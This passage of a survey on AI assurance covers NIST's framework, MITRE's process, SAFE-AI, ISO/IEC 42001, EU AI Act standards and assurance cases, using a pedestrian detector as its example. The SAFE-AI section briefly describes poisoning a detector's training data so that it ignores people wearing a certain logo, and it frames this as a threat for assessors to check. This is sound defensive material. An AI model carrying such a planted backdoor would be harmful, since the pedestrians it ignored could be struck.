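- the source of the test images, the method of labelling them and a check that none of them played a part in training
- the results for each limit, broken down by distance and by type of pedestrian
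- the conditions that the tests left out, such as city streets, and the known weaknesses of the images.

The last item matters as much as the results. Without a note on the weaknesses of SMIRK's synthetic images, for example, a reader might accept its ghost-braking figure without question.

The results also need an uncertainty estimate. Suppose the detector misses 50 of 1,000 pedestrians, or 5%. If the images are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 3.7% to 6.5%, which is below the 7% limit. If the detector instead misses five of 100, the rate is still 5%, but the interval runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%, so the true rate could easily exceed the limit. Both intervals are too narrow if many of the images come from the same few scenes.

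NIST does not set a minimum number of test images or a maximum miss rate. A rival could test on 100 images, find a miss rate of 20%, document this carefully and decide that the result was good enough for its purposes. NIST advises an organisation to halt development or deployment when a risk is unacceptable, but the organisation decides which risks are unacceptable.

### The two approaches compared

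| | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | MITRE's process |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | The organisation, and each AI system that it chooses to examine | One AI-enabled system in its intended use |
| Output | No set document; the organisation records its results as it sees fit, sometimes as a profile | An assurance plan with 13 parts; the 2025 defence version adds an assurance case |
| Required evidence | Documented measurements, with metrics and amounts left to the organisation | Testable requirements and a risk assessment supported by tests, with no fixed thresholds |
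| Acceptance decision | The organisation decides whether to proceed, judging by its own tolerance for risk | People listed in the plan approve the outcome; in the 2025 version, stakeholders accept the case |
| Who checks | Experts who did not build the system, from inside or outside the organisation | Independent testers and an authorising body, in MITRE's outline of roles |
| Legal force | None by itself; a law or contract can make it binding | None by itself; a law or contract can make it binding |

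NIST's breadth is most useful to an organisation with many systems. A bank that runs 300 models cannot write a 13-part plan for each. It first has to find them all, decide which ones could do serious harm and make somebody responsible for them. NIST's Govern function covers these steps, as well as the risks of buying AI from other companies and the safe retirement of old systems. PM4, the part of MITRE's plan for governance policies, assumes that the organisation has already written some.

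MITRE's process is easier to review because it produces a specific plan. If the monitoring part of the plan, LA5, assigns nobody to watch the system, a reviewer can see this and send the plan back. A company that says it "aligns with" NIST's framework may have no single document for an outsider to check.

An organisation can use both. If a carmaker has a complete assurance plan for its detector, it would already have much of what Map, Measure and Manage call for in that system's case. The plan would contribute much less to Govern, because a document about one detector cannot show that the company knows about its other AI systems.

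### MITRE's map of assurance terms

Differences in vocabulary, which took up so much of the teams' time in MITRE's pilots, also make it harder to combine frameworks. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) tries to sort out the terms. Paul Ward was also one of the five people who wrote MITRE's process. The "landscape" is a diagram with a glossary. Its "Trustworthy AI" heading covers 11 categories, such as Effective, Safe and Governable, which together contain 66 specific assurance needs.

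Ward and colleagues found about 50 documents that contained some scheme for AI assurance and picked the ten most comprehensive. They began their list of concepts with two of these, NIST's framework and a 2020 review of AI principles by Fjeld and colleagues. Where a document joined two ideas, as NIST does with "secure and resilient", they separated the ideas and defined each. Where documents used different words for the same idea, they chose one word.

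The team then added concepts from the other eight documents, checked the definitions against established standards and grouped the needs into categories. AI specialists reviewed the result, and stakeholders tried it out. Finally, the team sampled the remaining documents at random until new ones led to no more changes.

This method is a reasonable way to collect risks that people have already written about, but it would miss any that the documents don't mention, and the documents date from mid-2023 or earlier. Ward and colleagues intend the landscape to be used with MITRE's protocol for discovering risks, where it may remind a team of something it has overlooked. They do not mean it to replace an organisation's own framework.

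Separating the terms helps teams see what to test. Resilience, for instance, appears under Effective, Secure and Safe. A pedestrian detector might recover quickly from a hacked software update but fail for several seconds after the car leaves a dark tunnel. A team that treats "secure and resilient" as one item could test recovery from the hack and forget to test how the detector handles the change in light.

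### What a mapping can prove

Ward and colleagues also list the parts of NIST's framework that cover each need. "Responsive", one of the needs under Human Empowered, has no match in NIST's framework or in the review by Fjeld and colleagues. NIST users may want to consider this need, although they may already address it under another name.

This one gap is more informative than the many matches. Ward and colleagues started from two documents, one of which was NIST's framework, so much of the landscape was bound to match it. Their table is therefore not independent evidence that NIST's framework is complete.

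The mapping of "Transparent" to NIST's framework has a different weakness. The term appears in at least six of the 11 categories, including Private, Equitable and Governable. The glossary adds a qualifier to its general definition for each category, since openness about personal data differs from openness about unequal error rates. But in all six places, the term maps to the same four of NIST's seven characteristics and three of its four functions. A team working on the hospital robot could look up transparency under Private, because patients should know what the camera records, or under Equitable, because they should know whether the robot reads some skin tones less accurately. The team would find the same long list in either place.

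Other entries depend on judgement. "Reliable" matches Map under Effective but not under Safe, for no stated reason.

A more careful mapping would specify how two items relate. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) does this for NIST's framework and the organisation's own catalogue of security and privacy controls. Each entry gives the type of relation and a score for its strength. For example, Govern 1 is a subset of one control, with a strength of 10, and intersects with two others, each with a strength of 8. The difference matters to a company that wants to reuse existing work. If Govern 1 is a subset of a control that the company has fully carried out, the company has covered Govern 1 too. If the two only intersect, the company's work on the control may all fall outside Govern 1.

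Even a perfect mapping only compares documents, so it provides no evidence about a system. "Reliable" matches NIST's "valid and reliable" whether the detector misses 1% of pedestrians or 40%. A mapping can still help a company avoid writing the same policy twice and find a missing topic.

### SAFE-AI: from attacks to security controls

MITRE has also linked its work to NIST's Risk Management Framework, which is separate from the AI Risk Management Framework. Federal agencies generally follow this procedure to secure their information systems. It has seven steps: Prepare, Categorize, Select, Implement, Assess, Authorize and Monitor. In the Select step, an agency chooses safeguards from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. In the Authorize step, a senior official formally decides whether to accept the remaining risk, a decision that the AI framework does not include.

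Assessors trained on ordinary software may overlook attacks specific to AI. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) wrote *SAFE-AI* for these assessors because NIST had not yet adapted SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls, to AI. The guide starts from the attacks in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue and links them to SP 800-53 controls.

Kressel and colleagues divide a system into four elements. The *environment* is the infrastructure, including networks and storage. The *AI platform* is the application software, AI software and operating system. The *AI model* turns inputs into outputs, and the *AI data* are the examples used to train and tune it. Assessors must deal with each risk in at least one element. For each threat, Kressel and colleagues set out the controls, possible mitigations and residual risk. They also provide interview questions and answers for assessors.

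If an attacker adds images of people wearing a certain logo to a pedestrian detector's training set and labels those people "background", the detector may learn to ignore anyone with that logo. An assessor looking at the data would ask who can add images and who checks the labels. An assessor looking at the model would ask where it came from, because a carmaker that buys a trained model may inherit the fault without seeing the images. The same control, recording where components come from, therefore leads to different questions for different elements.

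Existing controls, such as input checks, need new guidance for machine-learning systems. Ordinary software can reject a date of birth that contains letters. But a photograph of a road sign with an attacker's pattern on it is still correctly formatted, so a format check accepts it.

Kressel and colleagues also explain that a model becomes sensitive if it changes after processing confidential records. An agency then has to assume that the records are part of the model and that someone could extract them with the right queries. A model that processes the records without changing cannot later leak them as a direct result. If a hospital retrained its robot on images of patients, it would have to protect the model file as carefully as the images, and developers could no longer copy that file freely to a less secure test computer.

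SAFE-AI changes only three of the seven steps in NIST's framework. It adds to four of the 18 tasks in Prepare, for example by having agencies find AI experts and reconsider how much AI risk they will tolerate. It also adds guidance to Select and Assess. Kressel and colleagues consider the other four steps, including Monitor, largely unaffected. This view is easier to defend for security than for performance, because a model can become less accurate as the world changes, even without an attack.

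A SAFE-AI assessment does not cover reliability, fairness or explainability, so a detector could do well in it and still miss one pedestrian in five. In MITRE's assurance plan, the assessment's findings would supply the security part of the risk assessment in SC3, and the team would need other evidence for the rest.

### NIST's later profiles

NIST has extended its AI framework mainly through profiles. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a July 2024 profile on generative AI, which describes risks specific to that technology and proposes actions to manage them. Kressel and colleagues reproduce the profile's list of 12 risks, though they attribute it to the original framework. The risks include "confabulation" (confidently stating false information), easier access to information about weapons, leaks of personal data and the use of untraceable components.

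The profile makes the framework more specific about which risks to look for. For example, it lists confabulation, so a company with a chatbot doesn't have to identify that risk itself. The profile is of little help with a pedestrian detector, because the detector doesn't generate text or images.

In April 2026 NIST published a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile will point operators towards specific risk management practices to consider when they use AI. The note does not yet give operators any practices to apply.

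*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft from December 2025, covers protecting AI systems, using AI to defend computer networks, and resisting attacks that use AI. It belongs to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, which is separate from the risk framework despite the similar name, and follows its structure. Seven of the draft's nine authors work at MITRE and two at NIST, so the two organisations worked together on it.

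The draft's announcement also mentions a project to adapt the SP 800-53 controls to AI systems, which is what SAFE-AI was meant to do. If NIST completes that work, agencies will have official guidance and less need for MITRE's.

In November 2026, NIST (2026) released another draft, a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them, with comments due by 18 December. It focuses on attacks on AI agents, which are systems that act with some independence. The taxonomy would give NIST's future security guides a common vocabulary, much as ATLAS does for SAFE-AI.

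### From "AI" to "SI"

The November draft refers to "SI systems", and NIST has renamed the work by Megas and colleagues the *Cyber SI Profile*. The change follows Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 and which also led the Pentagon to rename its AI office. According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, the order covers new reports, websites, policy documents and other official communications, while existing laws, contracts and published documents keep the old term.

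Under the order, SI includes everything that federal law already defines as AI. That definition covers any machine-based system, such as a pedestrian detector, that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, applies the new term to routine banking tasks such as credit decisions and fraud detection. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

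Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a definition of SI for Congress to consider. Until Congress acts, the existing definition of AI remains law.

For people who work on assurance, the change is mostly a nuisance. Giella found some agencies still using "AI" in December. NIST had renamed its main page by 30 September, but the page still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework". Anyone searching for federal guidance now has to try both terms, and Wiley Rein's lawyers warn that federal terminology may diverge from that of international standards, state laws and company policies. "SI" also has other meanings at NIST. It usually stands for the International System of Units, and in SP 800-53 it marks the "system and information integrity" controls, so SI-10 is about checking inputs,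 not super intelligence.

### The draft of version 2.0

NIST was already revising its framework before the name changed. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instruction most directly affects Govern 3, which in version 1.0 gives priority to diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that manages AI risk. NIST's summary of the instruction does not mention harmful bias, which is part of one of the seven characteristics. Carmakers would still have to look for some kinds of bias, because a detector that often misses wheelchair users is unsafe.

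On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) announced a draft of its *SI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, the successor to version 1.0, and asked for public comments. An illustration with the announcement shows the same four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Version 2.0 is still a draft, so a company that has promised a customer that it will follow NIST's framework should check which version its contract names.

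## What certification to ISO and European standards checks

NIST does not certify organisations that follow its framework. A company that wants an outsider to confirm that it manages AI properly can seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. This management-system standard covers how the company runs its work on AI. According to Hyperproof, which sells compliance software, ISO defines an AI management system as the parts of an organisation that set policies and objectives for responsible AI, and the processes for achieving them.

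The EU's AI Act sets requirements for each "high-risk" AI system itself, and its maker can use European standards to show that the system meets them.

### The clauses of ISO/IEC 42001

The standard has ten clauses, as the Cloud Security Alliance explains. The first three cover scope, references and definitions, and the other seven contain the requirements.

| Clause | Requirement | What the maker of a pedestrian detector might show an auditor |
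|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Define the organisation's role in AI, the people with a stake in it and the limits of the management system | A statement that the system covers the driver-assistance division |
| 5. Leadership | Set an AI policy and assign responsibilities | A policy signed by the chief executive |
| 6. Planning | Assess AI risks, plan how to treat them and set objectives | A risk register that includes missed pedestrians and ghost braking |
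| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents | Training records for the people who label images |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans, including risk and impact assessments | Test results and approvals for each release |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits and hold management reviews | An internal audit report and the minutes of the meeting that discussed it |
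| 10. Improvement | Correct failures to meet requirements and deal with their causes | A log of a labelling error, its cause and the correction |

These clauses are compulsory for certification. Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives, which cover policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the AI life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use of AI, and relations with suppliers and customers. A company does not have to adopt all 38, but Mohandas explains that it must justify including or excluding each one in a *statement of applicability*.

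A maker that trains its own network on its own images might exclude some of the controls on suppliers, but one that buys a trained network could not reasonably do so, because the supplier's data may contain faults that the maker never sees. Matt Davies of SureCloud, another compliance-software company, reports that companies regularly mark half of Annex A "not applicable" without supporting evidence, and that auditors check this first.

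The other annexes help companies apply the standard. Splunk's *What Is ISO 42001 for AI?* explains that Annex B gives guidance on the controls, which a company may adopt, modify or ignore. Annex C lists possible objectives and sources of risk, and Annex D covers combining the AI management system with those based on other standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality.

Two further standards give more detailed guidance. ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023, adapts ISO 31000's general risk-management method to AI. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, covers impact assessment, which looks at a system's effects on individuals, groups and society. In a risk assessment, the detector's maker might rank the chance of a recall alongside the chance of a collision. In an impact assessment, it would look at who is harmed, and might find that wheelchair users face more harm than other pedestrians. Both standards are guidance, so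 companies do not get certificates for following them.

### From application to surveillance audit

The maker applies to a certification body, usually a private company, and describes its sites, its staff and the work it wants the certificate to cover. If that scope includes the division that sells the detector but not the one that trains the network, the auditors may never visit the people whose work most affects safety.

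Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets rules for auditing management systems of every kind. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for AI, including what auditors must know and how much time they need for an audit. An auditor who knew only about information security might confirm that the maker stores its test images safely but not check whether the same images were in the training set.

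The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents, including the statement of applicability, and decide whether the company is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, they interview staff and examine records to check whether the company does what its documents describe. If they find a major failure, such as a complete lack of internal audits, the company must correct it before it can be certified. For a minor failure, a credible plan to correct it is enough. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate.

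The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit every year, according to an online index of controls called *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*. The company needs another full audit to renew the certificate.

Auditors have time to check only a sample of the records. Suppose the detector's maker issued 200 software updates in a year and skipped the required safety review for ten of them. An auditor who picks ten updates at random has a 59% chance of finding none of the unreviewed ones. The chance of finding at least one rises if the auditor looks for the riskiest changes, and falls sharply if the company chooses which records to show.

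### How a certified company can have a failing detector

Suppose the detector's maker adopts SMIRK's 7% limit on missed pedestrians, and a new version misses 9%. The responsible manager approves it anyway because it causes less ghost braking, records the reason and sets a date for a fix. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum miss rate, so the auditors could object only if the release broke the company's own rules. If those rules allow such exceptions, the certificate remains valid.

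In that case the company at least knows about the problem. It could also have a detector that misses 5% of pedestrians in daylight and 20% at dusk, but test it only on daylight images. If a fifth of the detector's encounters with pedestrians happen at dusk, it misses 8% overall, but the test record shows 5% and has all the required signatures. The auditors do not run the detector, so they would discover the problem only if they asked which conditions the images covered and knew enough to doubt the answer.

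Defenders of management-system standards can reply that a certificate was never meant to guarantee performance, and that disciplined processes make failures more likely to come to light. For example, if drivers complained that the car braked too late at dusk, a company with a working complaints procedure would notice the pattern, trace it to the test images and collect new ones. The next surveillance audit would check that it had done so. Without such a procedure, the company might not connect the complaints.

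This reply is plausible, but there is little evidence for it in AI. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, call it a "widely accepted premise" that design and governance processes shape how a system behaves. They do not test this premise, which they say would require following many systems over a long time. They also cite an earlier review which found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI lacked even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

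A simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies would not show whether the audits improve detectors. Careful companies are probably more likely to seek certificates, so they might have better detectors even if the audits achieved nothing. A fairer test would measure companies' failure rates before and after certification, and compare the change with that in a similar group that had to wait for certification.

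### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system has a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring or law enforcement. The second is when the system is a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product.

Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act set requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to have a quality management system.

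Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, citing the late arrival of standards and national authorities.

| Type of system | Duties apply from | Who assesses conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | The provider |
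| Annex III biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | 2 December 2027 | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Whoever assesses the product under its own safety law |
| Products under the laws in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and aircraft | Most duties do not apply directly | Authorities under the product's own safety law |

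A *notified body* is an organisation that a national government has designated to assess products under EU law.

The pedestrian detector falls in the last row when it is part of a car. The EU intends to add equivalent requirements to the laws for products in that row "in due course". Until recently, the same detector sold for forklift trucks would have fallen in the third row, but the Omnibus moved machinery to Section B. It also requires the Commission, the EU's executive, to add matching AI requirements to the machinery law by August 2028.

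MITRE's hospital robot would probably be in the third row, because it measures patients' vital signs. A notified body for medical devices would check the robot against the AI Act's requirements as part of its normal assessment. The notified body would have much more power than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor. Under Annex VII of the Act, it can examine the training and test data and demand more tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own, and as a last resort it can ask for access to the trained model. It could therefore check for itself whether the robot's camera gives wrong pulse readings for some patients.

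The Act does not set numerical targets either. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must justify for the system's intended purpose. But the assessment covers a particular system and its documented performance, so a provider cannot pass it with good procedures alone.

Providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance. They check their quality system and technical documentation, then sign a declaration that the AI system conforms. Authorities can investigate once the system is on the market, but no outsider has to check it beforehand, so a hiring tool that rejects good candidates because of their names could go on sale.

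A company that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the duties apply can also keep selling that system without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. For a system with a learned component, how long the exemption lasts depends largely on whether retraining counts as a significant change, since retraining can change the system's behaviour without changing its architecture, camera or manual.

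### What a harmonised standard adds

Article 15 requires "appropriate" accuracy, which is too vague for an engineer to test against. The European Commission therefore asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn the Act's requirements into technical specifications. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for the specifications to cover, including data quality, human oversight, accuracy and conformity assessment.

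Once CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act. If the Commission approves the standard, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal, making it a *harmonised standard* with legal effect. A provider that follows the standard gets a *presumption of conformity*: authorities must assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The presumption covers only those requirements, so a provider that follows a standard on logging still has to show that its system is accurate.

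Providers may prove compliance without following the standards, but this is harder and sometimes rules out self-assessment. Some of the product laws in Section A let a manufacturer assess its own product if it applies harmonised standards. When the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can use this option only if it also applies harmonised standards, or specifications adopted by the Commission, covering all the Act's requirements on the system itself.

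No manufacturer could yet do that with standards alone. European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 there was one harmonised standard, which covers the provider's quality management system.

That standard is EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's draft was *prEN 18286* (2025), and the two bodies adopted the final version on 12 July 2026. It gained its legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The standard helps a provider comply with Article 17 by setting requirements for governance, documentation and control of a system throughout its life.

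An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not a substitute because, according to the European Commission, the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality system that the Act requires. Under the standard, a company manages AI in line with objectives that it largely sets for itself, whereas Article 17 requires it to ensure that each high-risk system complies with the law. iTeh Standards' *Information technology*, a catalogue entry from a company that sells standards, lists a 2026 version of ISO/IEC 42001 adopted in Europe. This may confuse buyers, because a European standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

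EN 18286 is also a standard for processes, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says the new standard "changes everything". The standards that deal with the system itself are unfinished. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, a government website, lists drafts on risk management (prEN 18228), logging, transparency and human oversight (the three parts of prEN 18229), computer vision (prEN 18281) and cybersecurity (prEN 18282). CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is the version of prEN 18228 that went to national members for comment in May.

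The computer vision draft would matter most for a camera-based system. Its title includes "evaluation methods", which suggests it will specify how to measure a miss rate and leave the provider to decide what rate is acceptable.

The delays have led CEN and CENELEC to allow a shorter approval process for AI standards. Normally, national members comment on a draft and later hold a formal vote on the revised text. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the AI standards can skip this vote if members approve the draft at the comment stage. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. The two bodies call the measure exceptional and temporary. Companies get the standards sooner, but a company could follow one with a known weakness and still have the presumption of conformity.

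Outsiders also find it hard to see how the committees work. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The concern is reasonable, because the committees include experts from companies that will have to follow the standards.

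### Outside assurance providers

Besides certification bodies and notified bodies, consultancies, testing laboratories and university teams examine AI systems for companies that want an independent opinion. The value of that opinion depends on the provider's independence, access and competence, and on what happens if the opinion is wrong.

The company being assessed normally chooses and pays the assurance provider, which gives the provider a reason to avoid upsetting it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 limits this conflict of interest by barring certification bodies from selling advice on management systems, but the client still pays for the audit. An internal team has a worse conflict of interest but usually has access to more information. Kim and colleagues note that outsiders may lack access to critical data. A notified body has legal rights to such data, while a consultancy can see only what its contract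 allows.

Buyers find it hard to judge an auditor's competence because training and accreditation for AI auditors are still at an early stage. The European Union tries to solve this for notified bodies with a list of codes that define what each body may assess. To assess the hospital robot, a body would need the code for medical devices and could also need the code for AI that processes images and video. A body with experience only of software that analyses text would not qualify for the image and video code.

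The best-known European case on liability concerns breast implants made by PIP, a French manufacturer that secretly filled them with industrial silicone. The German company TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to inspect the implants, visit unannounced or read the manufacturer's business records, but had to act once it had evidence that the implants might not comply. The court left the conditions for compensation to national law. EU law on medical devices now requires unannounced visits, but a buyer of an AI system should not assume that a certifier would pay for harm the system causes.

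### A prototype for third-party assurance

Kim and colleagues, a team at Carnegie Mellon University, designed a process for outside experts to assess an AI system at several points in its development. They distinguish this from an audit, which in their usage looks mainly at a finished system's results and tends to be punitive. (An ISO audit is closer to what they call assurance, because it examines processes.) Their prototype has four instruments:

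- a responsibility matrix, which shows how far each group of people should be involved at each stage, from the decision to use AI through to monitoring
- an interview protocol with questions for leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected communities
- a maturity matrix, which rates both the process and the outcome for each topic as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading
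- a report template with recommendations and an overall grade.

The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents. The lowest of the four grades means the assessor did not have enough access to judge the system. The second means the system falls short of basic industry expectations. A system with the third grade meets those expectations but lacks evidence of best practice, and one with the top grade meets best practice too. Giving the lowest grade for poor access is a good idea because it discourages a company from hiding a bad test result and then advertising the assessment.

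Rating process and outcome separately would also reveal that the certified company's detector is failing. The company might score "industry-leading" for its testing and "lagging" for the results. But Kim and colleagues give every topic equal weight, so the miss rate would count no more than how well the detector fits the company's existing workflow. Because the field has no agreed standards for each rating, they based theirs on earlier research and their own experience.

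The team tried the prototype on two real systems. The first was a tool that labels business documents at a large private company, where the team interviewed four employees. The company had already stopped using the tool, so nobody could test whether the recommendations improved it. The second was a tool, still in testing, to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The team interviewed seven people there, including three users. It did not interview anyone from the affected communities in either trial, although the process calls for it. People seeking housing might have pointed out problems that the agency's staff could not see.

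Kim and colleagues also interviewed six experts, three from large financial companies, two from a carmaker and one from a non-profit. They recruited the experts through their own contacts and referrals, and described the framework to each in a ten-minute presentation. The experts could judge whether the framework sounded sensible, but had not used it.

The trials suggest that the process can identify problems specific to a system. However, the people who designed the prototype also ran both trials, and they developed the maturity matrix during the first trial and then applied it to that same trial. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory. To show that the process works, they would want a randomised study that follows organisations over several years and compares the process with other approaches. An easier first step would be to have two independent teams assess the same system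 and compare their grades.

The British government wants to develop the whole assurance market. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from September 2025, identifies problems with the quality of assurance, the supply of skilled people and access to information. The government plans to bring together interested organisations to develop a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on the information that assurance providers need. These could lead to a scheme for certifying or registering professionals. The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods. A register would help a carmaker find a competent assessor, but the assessor would still need the carmaker's permission to see the images that its detector got wrong.

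## How an assurance case is built and checked

Even after seeing every image that a detector got wrong, an assessor still has to decide whether those errors matter. An assurance case is meant to help with that decision. The defence version of MITRE's process builds the case around one top-level claim.

The idea of an assurance case comes from British safety regulation. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) recounts that a government committee in the 1970s found that people complied with rules prescribing specific precautions without thinking, and that the rules were often out of date by the time they took effect. Britain therefore began to require companies to assess their own risks and justify their precautions in a *safety case*, an assurance case about safety. Britain later applied the same approach to offshore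 oil and the railways.

Early safety cases were almost entirely prose, according to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*. Long arguments are hard to follow in prose. The case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs as Judges*).

### The two main notations

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came from York, draws the argument as a tree.

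| Part of the argument | Symbol in GSN | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Goal", a rectangle | States something that must be true |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Explains how smaller claims add up to a larger one |
| Evidence | "Solution", a circle | Points to a test report, an inspection record or similar |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Defines terms and scope |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | States something that the developers take as true without supporting it in the case |

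Black-headed arrows connect a claim to its support, and white-headed arrows connect it to its context. A hollow diamond marks a part that the developers have not finished.

The other main notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), has three basic parts. Claims correspond to GSN's goals, arguments to its strategies, and evidence to its solutions, so an engineer who can read one notation can soon read the other.

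Context and assumptions are easy to confuse. A context box might give a definition of "country road", which cannot be false. An assumption might be that the radar detects every pedestrian in the car's path. If that is false, the car may hit somebody however good its neural network is.

### A small case for the pedestrian detector

A much simplified case for a detector like SMIRK's, with invented test results, might look like this:

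- Claim 1: The network detects pedestrians accurately enough for emergency braking.
  - Context: The car is on a country road within the operating domain.
  - Assumption: The radar notices every pedestrian in the car's path.
  - Strategy: Consider each hazard that a detection error can cause.
    - Claim 2: The network misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
      - Evidence: In a test, it missed 50 of 1,000.
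    - Claim 3: The network makes false detections in at most 0.1% of images.
      - Evidence: In a test, it made them in 10 of 20,000.

The case looks persuasive because both results are within their limits even after allowing for sampling error. SMIRK's real case is far longer, and its developers followed AMLAS, a method that sets out the claims and evidence needed for a learned component.

### Attacking the case and repairing it

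A reviewer then looks for defeaters, which *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) divides into two kinds. An *undercutting* defeater shows that the support for a claim is inadequate, although the claim may still be true. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false.

The reviewer might start with the labels on the test images. If the labellers overlooked distant pedestrians in dark clothing, the test did not count the network's failures to detect them, which would undercut Claim 2. The developers could have a second team relabel a sample of the images, then add the result to the case.

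The reviewer might also ask how many attempts the developers needed. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that almost any system can be said to have "passed N tests" if nobody counts the failures along the way. Suppose a network really misses 8% of pedestrians. It has about a 13% chance of missing no more than 70 in a test of 1,000, which would make it appear to meet the 7% limit. If the developers train ten such networks and test each on new images, there is about a three in four chance that at least one will pass. To repair the case, they would have to test their chosen network once on fresh images and report the result, whatever it was.

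The strategy also has a gap, because a network with an average miss rate of 5% could still miss a man holding an umbrella in every frame until the car hits him. SMIRK's developers addressed this with their rule about sequences of five frames, which could become Claim 4, with its own test.

Someone then tests the network at dusk and finds that it misses 20% of pedestrians. This rebuts Claim 2, and rewording the argument cannot fix it. The developers can retrain the network and repeat the tests, or they can restrict the operating domain to daylight. The second option seems like less work, but it requires a new claim that the car can tell when it is too dark and switch the function off.

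*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett et al., 2025) applies the same rule to cases for general-purpose models, so that if reviewers cannot refute a defeater, the developers must change the argument or the system. The team should keep the defeaters and their answers on record so that later reviewers can see which doubts it considered. Version 3 of GSN added symbols for recording them, according to the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021).

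### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield, a safety engineer in London, and John Rushby, a computer scientist at the American research institute SRI, developed Assurance 2.0 to make this kind of attack systematic. They noticed that in many assurance cases the smaller claims only suggest that the larger one is true. They want each step to be *deductive* wherever possible, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are.

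Claims 2, 3 and 4 do not guarantee Claim 1, because a detection error might cause harm in some other way. The step becomes deductive if the developers add a *side-claim* that they have considered every way a detection error can cause harm. The side-claim gives reviewers a specific statement to challenge, although it does not make the car safer. The developers have to support it with a hazard analysis. Until they can, they leave it unsupported in the diagram as a reminder that the step is incomplete.

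Assurance 2.0 originally allowed only five kinds of step. *Concretion* makes a vague claim precise, for example by replacing "accurately enough" with a 7% limit. *Decomposition* splits a claim into parts, such as one for each hazard. *Substitution* replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, for example by replacing a claim about real roads with one about simulated images. *Calculation* works out one value from others, and *evidence incorporation* connects a claim to a test or inspection. Bloomfield and Rushby later added a sixth kind, for arguing that a claim is false.

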